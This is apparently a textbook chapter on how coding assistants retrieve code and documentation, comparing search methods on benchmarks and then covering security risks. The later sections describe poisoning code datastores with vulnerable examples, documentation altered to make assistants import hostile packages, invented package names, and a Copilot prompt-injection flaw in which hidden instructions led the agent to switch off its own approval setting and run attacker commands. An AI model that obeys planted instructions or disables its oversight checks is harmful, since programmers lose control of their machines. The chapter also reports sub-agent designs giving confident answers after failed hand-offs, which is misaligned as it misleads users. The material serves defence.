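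### One change, many files

Suppose the retailer's website has a function, `refund_days(product)`, that gives the number of days a customer has to return a product. A programmer notices that it ignores the exception for earphones with a broken seal. She asks the assistant to change the function's signature, meaning its name and the inputs it takes, to `refund_days(product, seal_broken)`. The assistant has to find:

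- the definition, in `policy.py`, where it will make the change
- the callers, such as `checkout.py` and `emails.py`, which use the function and still supply only one input
- the tests, which check the function's answers and will need new cases
- the documentation, which explains the function to other programmers

One or two passages were enough to answer the employee's question about headphones, but here the assistant needs to find every caller. Any it misses may crash the first time a customer uses that part of the website.

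### Four ways to search

Embedding search works on code much as it does on policies. A query such as "how long customers have to return a product" should find the definition of `refund_days`, and also a documentation page that never mentions the function by name. Embedding search is less suited to finding the function's callers. The chunk of `checkout.py` that calls `refund_days` is mostly about payments, so its embedding may be far from the query's. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues add that fixed-size chunks can split a function in two, and that many parts of a large project have similar wording.

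Exact text search usually means grep, a program that prints every line containing a given string or pattern. Searching for `refund_days` finds the definition, the direct callers and any test that uses the name. It misses a documentation page that only mentions a "returns window". It can also miss a caller that imports the function under another name, unless the agent notices the import and searches for the new name. Grep is useful only if the agent knows or guesses a string to look for.

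A third approach is to map the repository's structure. Aider, an open-source assistant, lists files and ranks them by how they import and refer to one another, using PageRank, an algorithm first developed for ranking web pages. A call graph is more detailed and records which functions call which. Given `refund_days`, it can return all the callers it knows about, which is nearly what the programmer needs. But the graph may miss a call if a settings file stores the function's name as text and the website looks it up while running, whereas grep would find the name in that file.

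The fourth approach hands the search to a sub-agent. The main agent describes what it needs, and the sub-agent searches and reads files in its own context window and returns a short summary. This keeps long file listings out of the main agent's context, where they could distract it. But the main agent then depends on the summary, so if the sub-agent finds four callers of a function and lists only three, the main agent has no sign that one is missing.

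### RepoCoder and CodeRAG-Bench

Earlier tools mostly completed code as a programmer typed. Unfinished code makes a poor query, because it doesn't yet contain the part that the programmer needs help with. RepoCoder, a method from 2023, dealt with this by searching twice:

1. It searches the repository for code similar to the unfinished code.
2. The model drafts a completion from the results.
3. It searches again, with the draft as part of the query.
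4. The model writes a new completion from the new results.

Suppose the programmer is writing a returns form and has typed only a comment about showing the last return date. The first search finds code that handles dates. The model then drafts a call to `get_refund_days(item)`, which doesn't exist, but the name is close enough to `refund_days` for the second search to find the real function. A bad draft could also lead the second search to the wrong code.

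CodeRAG-Bench tested retrieval on a wider range of programming tasks and from more sources, including library documentation, tutorials and forum posts. Good documents improved the code that models wrote, but retrievers often missed those that shared few words with the request. *RepoNav* (2026) cites RepoCoder and CodeRAG-Bench as extensions of retrieval-augmented generation to whole repositories. RepoCoder always follows the same four steps, while the agentic search used by today's coding assistants does not follow a fixed sequence.

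### An index against a sub-agent

Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues compared two of the four approaches on SWE-QA, a benchmark of questions about real repositories. They used 720 questions about 15 Python projects, such as where a project uses a setting or how a class checks its inputs. One agent could search an embedding index, list the repository's structure and read files. The other planned its work and delegated searches to a sub-agent, which used grep and similar tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers out of 100, and a score of at least 70 counted as correct. Three software engineers also graded a sample of 800 answers, and their majority verdict matched Claude's on 84% of them.

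| Model | Correct, index (%) | Correct, sub-agent (%) | Cost per correct answer, index | Cost per correct answer, sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4 | 42.8 | $0.21 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2 | 44.2 | $1.05 | $1.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 39.7 | $0.18 | $0.86 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8 | 58.2 | $0.01 | $0.29 |
| All four | 65.2 | 46.2 | $0.32 | $0.74 |

The index did better than the sub-agent with every model, but much of the 19-point overall gap comes from Gemini 3 Flash. The other three models average 57.1% with the index and 48.4% with the sub-agent, a gap of about 9 points.

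Of the sub-agent design's 990 wrong answers, 41.8% arose at the hand-off, where the main agent either got no usable result from the sub-agent or failed to use the one it got. In 91% of these cases, the user still received a fluent, confident answer. The index agent most often failed because it never found the right code, which accounted for 53.6% of its wrong answers. It was also more likely to claim wrongly that the code did not exist.

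Hand-off failures explain at most part of the gap. They affected about 14% of the sub-agent design's answers, so even if all of those answers had been correct, the design would have scored only about 61%, still below 65.2%.

The experiment can't show whether grep or delegation was responsible for the rest, because it didn't test grep without a sub-agent or a sub-agent with an index. The two agents it compared also had a limit of 15 minutes and 80 steps per question, and a run that reached either limit counted as a failure. With Gemini 3 Flash, the sub-agent design made about 45 tool calls per question and the index agent about 9, so these limits may have hurt the sub-agent design more.

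The results also cover only one benchmark, one programming language and questions that required no code editing. Each question started a new session. Keeping search results out of the main context might help more in a day-long session with dozens of tasks, which Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues acknowledge they did not test. They built both agents with LangChain, a general-purpose toolkit, so the percentages don't apply directly to any commercial assistant.

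### The case for searching live files

All the SWE-QA repositories were fixed copies, which suits an index, but files keep changing during real work. After the assistant adds the second input to `refund_days`, an index that has not been updated will still return the version with one input, while grep reads the current file on disk. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues make this argument and warn that people rarely notice when a stale index leads to a wrong answer.

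The embeddings needed to keep an index current are cheap. Embedding all 15 repositories cost $0.43, and after an edit only the changed chunks need new embeddings. But someone has to build and run the software that detects each change, and some collections of files are too large or change too quickly to index at all.

Some experiments also favour live search. According to Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues, tests on SWE-Explore, a 2026 benchmark, showed that exploring a repository worked better than conventional retrieval for locating the lines relevant to a fix. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) compares a grep-based agent with LocAgent, which navigates a graph of the code. LocAgent scored 23.7 percentage points lower on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports and requests from Python projects.

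In the same paper, the grep-based agent, OpenAI's Codex, had the right file among its first five choices 96.7% of the time, but the right function only 83.2% of the time. In some of the failures, it stopped at the calling code and never reached the function that did the work. Offering it a call graph as an extra tool may not be enough, because in a trial on 20 tasks the agent mostly kept using grep. The paper's solution is to write the links between functions into the code as short comments, which grep can then find.

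*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct defence of grep, but it is weaker evidence than its title suggests. It compared grep with embedding search on 116 questions about long chat histories, not code, using ten pairings of a model with a harness, the software that runs the model and its tools. When search results went straight into the context window, grep scored higher in all ten. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, for example, scored 76.7% with grep and 75.0% with embeddings. When the harness instead saved the results to a file for the agent to open, embeddings scored higher in five of the ten. Although the search itself had not changed, GPT-5.4 in Codex fell from 93.1% to 55.2% with grep.

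The ten-out-of-ten result is weaker still because five of the pairings used a harness called Chronos, which started every question by giving the model the top 15 results from an embedding search. Its grep agents therefore had some help from embeddings. In a second experiment that also included the complete chat histories, embeddings won five of nine pairings. Chat questions also tend to have answers that appear word for word in the text, which suits grep. Sen and colleagues don't claim that grep is better in general, and they say the outcome may differ for code.

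### Adding an index to grep

An assistant can combine search methods. In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested what an index adds to an agent that already has grep. Their agent, SuperCoder, has an index that combines embeddings, BM25 for exact words, and a call graph. They ran SuperCoder with and without the index on 91 programming tasks in Go, Java and Python, three times each, using Claude Opus 4.7 throughout. They also ran OpenCode, a separate assistant built around text search.

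| Agent | Tasks solved (%) | Right file among the first five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SuperCoder with index | 50.4 | 84.5 |
| SuperCoder without index | 41.9 | 44.3 |
| OpenCode | 45.3 | 75.3 |

The index raised SuperCoder's success rate by 8.5 points, a statistically significant difference. With the index, SuperCoder led OpenCode by 5.1 points, which was not significant. Without it, SuperCoder was far worse than OpenCode at finding files, although both had text search. SuperCoder's developers designed it to use the index, so removing the index may have put it at an unusual disadvantage. The comparison with OpenCode is therefore probably a better guide to what a team already using a good grep-based agent would gain.

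Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, tested very small models that only find files for a larger agent. They tested each model with grep and other standard command-line tools, then with the same tools plus colgrep, which searches by meaning using a multi-vector model. Colgrep can also filter by exact text first, so an agent could require the string `refund_days` and then rank the matches by their relevance to opened products.

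They scored the agents with F1, which combines precision (the share of the chosen files that are relevant) with recall:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

If three files need changing and an agent names four, two of them correct, its precision is 50%, its recall is 67% and its F1 is 57%. After training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 67.3% with colgrep and 63.8% without it on SWE-bench Lite. On tasks in seven other programming languages, it scored 54.0% with colgrep and 50.2% without it.

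The agent with only grep, however, was better at finding the right function within a file, scoring 25.1% to the other agent's 9.5%. Training had rewarded both agents only for naming the right files. For the signature change, an agent might therefore do well to find likely files by meaning and then use grep to locate each call.

Both papers come from developers of the index they tested. SuperAGI makes SuperCoder, and one of the researchers at LightOn built colgrep. In both experiments the agent kept its text search when it gained the index, so the results support adding an index but provide little evidence about whether one could replace grep.

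### Different tasks favour different methods

*Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) tested retrieval methods on four kinds of task taken from the records of 25 projects. The methods had to find the files that the projects' developers had changed in response. The table gives the method with the highest mean reciprocal rank on each task. Qwen3, Jina and pplx are embedding models, and RepoMap ranks files by structure, as Aider does.

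| Given | Files to find | Best method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of a code change | Related tests | Qwen3, 4B | 0.32 |
| A reviewer's comment on one file | Other files needed to act on it | Jina, 0.5B | 0.30 |
| The output of a failing test | The source files at fault | RepoMap | 0.27 |
| An edit to one file | Other files that the edit affects | pplx, 4B (provisional) | 0.29 |

All of these scores are low. A retriever that always put the first relevant file in third place would score 0.33.

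RepoMap may lead on failing tests because a map can follow the link from the failed test to the file that contains the fault. The output names the test, but the faulty file may share little of its wording. RepoMap's top 20 included 83.7% of the relevant files on that task, compared with 50.5% for the Qwen3 model that led on related tests. Merging RepoMap's ranking with that of a larger Qwen3 model, using reciprocal rank fusion, raised recall at 20 on the first three tasks to 73.3%, from 70.7% for the better of the two alone.

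The last row matches the `refund_days` example, in which the assistant knows about one edit and has to find everything it affects. The best recall at 20 on that task was 71.1%, so a programmer who relied on a single ranked list would miss more than a quarter of the affected files. An agent can keep searching, but on the other three tasks, agents based on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never reached a relevant file in 27% to 35% of cases.

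Sometimes a repository doesn't contain the answer. Qin and Xie collected 50 problem reports whose cause lay elsewhere, for example in an outside library or a mistake by the user. They tested a rule that makes the system return nothing if its best match scores below a threshold. With the Jina model, the rule correctly returned nothing for 94% of these reports, but it also returned nothing for 62% of the questions that did have relevant files. Overall success fell from 48.9% to 33.4%, and it also fell with the other two methods tested.

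The rule looked better when the test also included 32 questions paired with an obviously wrong repository, since those are easy to reject. A company that tests its assistant on such mismatches could easily conclude that a threshold works. But a file can score high because it resembles the question, even if it doesn't contain the answer.

### When retrieved files stop helping

Finding more relevant files doesn't necessarily lead to more working code. *CodeGrep* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to search with grep and suggest files to a separate coding agent. Using the same coding agent throughout, the study tested three versions of the model, along with BM25 and a Jina embedding model, on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It measured precision on a different set of questions.

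| Source of suggested files | Precision (%) | Tasks solved (%) | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 25.8 | 631,000 |
| BM25 | 37.5 | 25.2 | 763,000 |
| Jina | 44.5 | 25.8 | 587,000 |
| CodeGrep, second version | 58.9 | 26.6 | 584,000 |
| CodeGrep, first version | 64.1 | 27.0 | 627,000 |
| CodeGrep, final version | 67.7 | 27.0 | 514,000 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that retrieval helps only above a certain precision. They describe BM25 as harmful at 37.5% precision, Jina as neutral at 44.5% and the final CodeGrep as useful at 67.7%, which would put the threshold between 45% and 68%.

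The two earlier versions of CodeGrep make this less convincing. The first version had a precision of 64.1% but saved almost no tokens, while Jina saved 7% with much lower precision. The share of tasks solved also varied little, from 25.2% to 27.0%, a difference of nine tasks out of 500. BM25's 25.2% equals a published average for the same agent with no retrieval.

The effect on token use is clearer. On the 94 tasks that the agent solved both with and without BM25's suggestions, they increased its token use by 38.6%. On 96 tasks that it solved both with and without the final CodeGrep, CodeGrep reduced token use by 15%. For example, on one task from the web framework Django, the agent without suggestions searched for "oauth2", a word from the bug report that appears nowhere in Django's code, and gave up after 74 actions. When given three likely files, it fixed the bug in 15 actions.

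Irrelevant files may not always be harmful. When Qin and Xie gave an agent randomly chosen irrelevant files at the start of 45 tasks, the share of tasks in which it reached a relevant file rose from 51% to 73%. But the agent also made more than twice as many tool calls, and the researchers ran each task only once. In both experiments, poor suggestions made the agent do more work, regardless of their effect on the result.

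### Documentation for the right version

Some of the code an assistant needs to understand is outside the company's repository. Suppose the retailer uses an outside library to pay refunds, and version 5 of that library renamed a function. The model learned mostly from code written for version 4, so it writes the old name and the program fails. Searching the retailer's repository could make this worse, because code that nobody has updated still uses the old name and looks like a good example to copy.

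The assistant first has to find out which version of the library the project uses, which most projects record in a file. It can then retrieve the documentation for that version. If the project still uses an older version, the newest documentation leads the assistant to write code for a version the project doesn't have. When the library is installed on the same computer, the assistant can also use grep to search the library's own code, which always matches the installed version.

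This should reduce version errors, but none of the experiments described here measured by how much. SWE-QA contains questions about a project's own code, and Agent Retrieval Bench scores which files a system finds. CodeRAG-Bench retrieves library documentation, but it scores whether the finished code works, which depends on much more than the version. A direct test would give a model the same tasks with no documentation, with the right version's documentation, and with another version's, then count the calls that the installed library rejects.

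An assistant also has to recognise when it needs outside documentation. The 50 reports that Qin and Xie collected include problems caused by an outside library, and similarity scores were an unreliable way to tell when the answer lay outside the repository. An error message that names the library is probably a better cue. Fetching web pages exposes the assistant to text that anyone could have written, a risk it already runs when it opens an unfamiliar repository.

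### What current tools use

Developers describe using a mixture of search methods. SuperAGI gives SuperCoder one tool that searches its index by meaning, exact words or structure, and another that lists a function's callers and the functions it calls. SuperCoder also has grep. The software keeps the index current by comparing the repository with its previous state and processing only what has changed. LightOn's colgrep runs entirely on the programmer's computer, so the code doesn't have to leave it. Cognition, another developer of coding agents, announced SWE-grep in 2025 as a model trained by reinforcement learning to find context quickly over several rounds of search.

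In an outside view of the best-known commercial assistants, Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues describe Cursor and Google's Antigravity as using an index, and Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex as searching live files with the help of sub-agents. These categories can overlap, because an assistant that can run commands can use any search program on the computer. Sen and colleagues, for example, gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI an embedding search by supplying a script for them to run.

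## Security risks of retrieved code and documentation

An employee who gets a wrong answer from a forged refund policy can check it against the signed document before acting on it. But when a coding assistant copies a flaw from a retrieved example, the flaw can end up in a program that runs all day on the retailer's website. A programmer has even less time to notice a problem when an agent is used, because the agent may install a package and run its own code before the programmer has read either.

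Code with a security flaw can also work normally. Suppose the programmer asks for a page where customers download their return labels. The customer's browser sends a file name, and the server opens that file. If the code accepts any name, a stranger could use the page to read files outside the labels folder, including ones that hold passwords. This weakness is called path traversal. Honest customers still get their labels, so an ordinary test of the page would pass.

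### Vulnerable examples in the datastore

Some coding assistants search a collection of existing code for functions similar to the one they have to write, then put the best matches in the prompt as examples. Developers often build these collections from public repositories, where anyone can publish.

*Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when some of the code examples are vulnerable. The researchers used about 12,000 functions from real projects, each in two versions, before and after a security fix. The clean datastore held only the fixed versions. For each request, the researchers added the vulnerable function that best matched it, and the system retrieved one example. The table gives the percentage of generated code that another language model judged vulnerable.

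| Model | Dense retrieval, clean | Dense retrieval, one planted | BM25, clean | BM25, one planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 42 | 27 | 30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 34 | 22 | 28 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 29 | 48 | 27 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 25 | 44 | 28 | 33 |

CodeLlama wrote vulnerable code 29% of the time with a clean datastore. A single planted example raised the rate by 19 percentage points to 48%, and planting nine examples per request raised it only to 53%. The paper's headline claim that one planted example can compromise 48% of generated code does not subtract the 29% baseline.

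Planted code did less harm with BM25 because BM25 rarely retrieved it. Only 5% of the examples it retrieved were vulnerable, compared with 38% for dense retrieval. CodeLlama's vulnerability rate still rose by six percentage points with BM25, which is more than that 5% could cause, so part of the rise is probably noise. Because the judging model was right in 77% to 81% of the cases the researchers checked by hand, the large differences under dense retrieval are more reliable than the small ones under BM25.

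An attacker who can't predict the requests has to plant far more vulnerable code. In one experiment, adding roughly 2,400 vulnerable functions, equal to a fifth of the datastore, raised CodeLlama's rate of vulnerable code under dense retrieval from 29% to 36%.

Those attackers could only choose from existing vulnerable functions, many of which fitted the request poorly. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, wrote their own by taking a safe function for a common task, introducing a weakness of their choice, and adding comments that falsely described the code as secure. They made one for each of 85 tasks, in Java and C, without using any knowledge of the system under attack.

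All 85 planted functions reached the top three results for their tasks. The generated code contained the chosen weakness in 93% of cases with Code Llama, and in 80% with both Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Rewording the requests made almost no difference. With Code Llama, the attack succeeded 78 times instead of 79.

The models copied some weaknesses less often than others. In ten of the tasks, the planted function used unsafe deserialization, which means rebuilding program objects from untrusted data. Each of the three models copied it in only five of the ten, perhaps because they had learned a safer method in training.

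These success rates apply only when the attacker guessed the task correctly. For eight of 50 other requests, planted code reached the top three results, and six of the resulting programs were vulnerable. The datastore had only about 12,000 other entries, so a planted function had far fewer entries to outrank than it would on a large public code site. All three models were also small.

An attacker can also interfere with the search itself. Xu and colleagues describe RAG-Pull, which alters requests so that their embeddings move closer to those of code the attacker has chosen.

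### Documentation that recommends a hostile package

Most programs depend on packages, pieces of code that other people publish for reuse. Python programmers usually install them from a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from npm. According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and neither reviews first-time uploads. A malicious package can steal files or passwords from the computer it runs on.

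A malicious package does little harm unless someone installs it. *ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) showed how altered documentation could lead a coding assistant to recommend one. As in PoisonedRAG, the attacker has to get a document retrieved and then make the model act on it. The attacker adds some text to raise the document's position in the search results, and other text, written like an ordinary code comment, to recommend the package.

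The researchers prepared the documents with sample questions and models of their own, then tested the documents on different questions and six other models. They counted an attack as successful when the generated code imported the attacker's package. The table shows some of the results in per cent. The left-hand column gives the genuine package that the attacker wanted to replace.

| Genuine package | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
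|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib (Python) | 67.7 | 9.7 | 19.4 | 25.8 |
| pandas (Python) | 36.0 | 38.4 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| requests (Python) | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| serde_json (Rust) | 56.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 51.2 |
| uuid (JavaScript) | 10.3 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 5.1 |

The paper's summary reports success rates above 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib. For matplotlib, the rate exceeded 50% with only one of the six target models, GPT-4o mini. The attack on the requests library used a misspelled name, which the models usually corrected. They were much worse at rejecting names that sounded like an improved version of the real package. They even accepted a name containing the word "malware" in 20% to 53% of cases, depending on the model.

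Ye and colleagues also stress that the attack can work when the altered documents make up only 0.01% of the datastore. That figure is low partly because most of the datastore has nothing to do with the package. The altered documents are about 3% of those that mention matplotlib. The results in the table come from a heavier attack, which altered every relevant document retrieved for the sample questions. For matplotlib, about seven of the ten documents the model received were altered.

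The attack's success also depends on the retriever. When the system used an embedding model the attacker had not prepared for, the success rate against pandas with GPT-4o mini fell from 36% to between 1% and 30%.

A language model prompted to detect the attack missed much of it, especially when it checked the documents one by one. An approved list of packages would work better. Ye and colleagues worry that such lists would push programmers even further towards a few popular packages, but a retailer that needs a few dozen well-known packages would lose little. The researchers got the attack to work on the coding tools Cursor and Copilot, though they did not measure how often it succeeded. They knew of no real attacks of this kind when they wrote the paper in 2025.

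### Instructions in a repository

A coding agent also reads text that can contain instructions, such as code comments and issues (problem reports that anyone can usually file on a public project). This text carries the same risk of indirect prompt injection as emails and web pages.

Many repositories include a file with instructions for coding agents, such as how to run the tests or format the code. Programmers want the agent to follow these instructions, which makes it harder to tell the agent to ignore instructions in files. If a programmer downloads a stranger's repository, that file may contain the stranger's commands.

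In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a report on a flaw of this kind in GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773). Copilot's agent could edit project files without asking, but it normally needed the programmer's approval to run commands. The setting that controlled approval was in a project file. A hidden instruction in source code, an issue or a web page could therefore make the agent edit that file to turn off approval, then run the attacker's commands on the programmer's computer. Rehberger had reported the flaw privately in June, and Microsoft fixed it in August.

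The approval step failed because the agent could edit the setting that enforced it. Such settings should be stored where the agent can't edit them, or the software should always require a person's approval before they are changed.

Better-trained models may follow fewer planted commands, as Anthropic's coding tests of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested, but an attacker doesn't always need a command. Park and colleagues planted false write-ups that contained no commands, and each took only 30 to 60 minutes to write.

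### Package names that models invent

An assistant can also recommend a dangerous package even when nobody has tampered with its sources. Models sometimes invent plausible package names. If an attacker has registered one of those names, a programmer who follows the advice installs the attacker's code. Researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

In a study presented at USENIX Security 2025, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names. According to Churilov, they generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The study collected 205,474 different invented names. *PackMonitor* (2026) gives the overall rate of invented packages as 19.7%.

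Churilov repeated the test with the same questions on five newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, did about as well as the others.

For commercial models, that is only slightly better than in the original study. The real improvement may be smaller still, because Churilov corrected a common counting error. Some Python packages have one name in the registry and another in code. For example, a programmer installs PyYAML but writes `import yaml`. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted many correct imports of this kind as inventions. Fixing this and other errors lowered each model's rate by about a fifth, and some of the same mistakes may have inflated the original study's rates. The newer models may also have seen the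 questions in training, which would make their rates too low.

Small models can hallucinate packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% without defences across eight models, several of them very small.

An invented package name is most useful to an attacker if models repeat it. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented, so one hostile package using such a name could reach users of several companies' assistants. More than half of these names were one character away from a real package's name.

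Attackers seem to have registered few of the package names that models invent so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had appeared in a registry about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers who registered the names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

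Models are much more easily misled when the user names a package that does not exist. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), researchers asked 17 models for help with a JavaScript package that did not exist, and 16 of them answered as if it did. The model with the lowest overall error rate in the study was fooled by a different invented package and described it as a Microsoft product, which might well persuade a programmer not to check.

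These errors come from parametric memory, so a lookup can prevent them. The simplest method is to have ordinary software check the package registry before the agent installs anything. *PackMonitor* describes a system that checks package names as the model writes them. Retrieval might also prevent these errors, but Churilov did not test agents that could look packages up.

*Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes a weaker method, which is to prompt the model to say whether each package exists and then have it rewrite the code using only the packages it has confirmed. If the model answers from the same memory that produced the invented package name, it may confirm its own mistake.

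Checking that a package exists in the registry doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name, because the check will pass. The software should therefore also check who published the package, when it first appeared and how many people use it. If the only match for a supposedly popular payment library is a week old, a person should review it before the agent installs it.

### Retrieving security advice

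Retrieval can also make generated code safer. After their study of poisoned examples, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed CodeGuarder, which they present in *Give LLMs a Security Course*. CodeGuarder searches a collection of lessons from past vulnerabilities. A language model prepares each lesson by recording what the vulnerable code was for, why it was unsafe and how its developers fixed it.

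When a programmer makes a request, CodeGuarder works as follows:

1. A language model splits the request into smaller tasks, such as reserving memory and copying text.
2. The system searches for lessons about each task.
3. It ranks the lessons, giving priority to mistakes that language models often make, and drops the less relevant ones.
4. It adds the remaining lessons to the prompt along with the usual code examples.

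In one test, GPT-4o copied `sprintf` from a retrieved example. This C function writes text into memory without checking whether it fits. When the prompt also contained a warning about `sprintf`, the model instead used `snprintf`, which limits how much it writes.

Across several models, CodeGuarder improved the rate of secure code by an average of 20% with a clean datastore, and by 32% and 22% in two tests with poisoned examples. According to the paper, the code still worked as well as before. In a separate test without retrieved code examples, 75.5% of the code generated with CodeGuarder was secure, compared with 69.8% for SafeCoder, which fine-tunes the model.

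Gadey and colleagues later tested CodeGuarder against their own planted functions. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Without CodeGuarder | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 80 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 80 | 60 |
| Code Llama 13B | 93 | 71 |

CodeGuarder helped every model, but it left the planted function in the prompt in 84 of 85 cases. The model then had a warning and a working example that contradicted the warning, and it often followed the example. The attack was not designed to get around CodeGuarder, so an attacker who knew about the defence might succeed more often. With Code Llama, the extra advice increased the average time per request from 5.2 to 9.2 seconds.

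A company could also let the assistant retrieve only code that its own programmers have reviewed. The assistant would have fewer examples to draw on, but an outsider could not add one just by publishing it. The collection of security lessons needs the same protection, since a false lesson could teach the assistant an unsafe fix.

### Safeguards for code that runs

Companies already have ways to control code that people write, and most of these also work on code from an assistant.

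| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned dependencies | A hostile new version of a package the project already uses | A package that was hostile when the project first added it |
| Tests | Code that fails to do its job | Weaknesses that normal use never triggers |
| Scanning | Familiar unsafe patterns and packages already reported as malicious | New malicious packages and unfamiliar mistakes |
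| Isolated execution | Damage to the programmer's computer while the agent works | Flaws in code that the company later puts on its website |
| Approval by a person | Actions that a person recognises as dangerous | Actions that look routine |

A project can pin its dependencies by recording the exact version of each package it uses, along with a hash, a short code calculated from the package's contents. If someone replaces the package, the hash no longer matches and the installation stops. But if the assistant recommends a malicious package and the programmer accepts it, the project will install that package every time. Pinning also keeps old vulnerabilities in place until someone updates the version.

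**Tests.** A normal test of the label page checks that a customer can download her label. To catch path traversal, a programmer has to add a test that requests a file outside the folder and checks that the server refuses. If the assistant writes both the code and the tests, it may overlook the same problem in both. Running a test also runs the code, including any hostile package it imports, so the isolation has to be in place first.

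**Scanning.** Some scanners search a program for unsafe patterns, such as a call to `sprintf`, and others compare its packages with lists of known malicious ones. The first kind is of little use against ImportSnare, because the malicious code is inside the package and the line that imports it looks normal. Ye and colleagues ran Bandit, a security scanner for Python, on code generated from altered documentation and on code generated from clean documentation, and found no significant difference in the number of security problems it reported.

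Running an agent inside a container or virtual machine isolates its programs from the rest of the computer. The container should hold no passwords or customer data and should connect only to the addresses the task requires. A hostile package can then do much less damage, though it could still change or steal the code in the container. Isolation does not stop a vulnerable function from working normally in testing and then being deployed.

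The agent can ask for approval before it installs a new package, runs an unfamiliar command, or sends data outside the company. If it asks about everything, people get used to clicking "yes", so it should ask only about actions that could do serious harm. The request should also include the information needed to make the decision. For example, a programmer may approve a package because its name looks familiar, but would have a reason to stop if the request also showed that the package was six days old.
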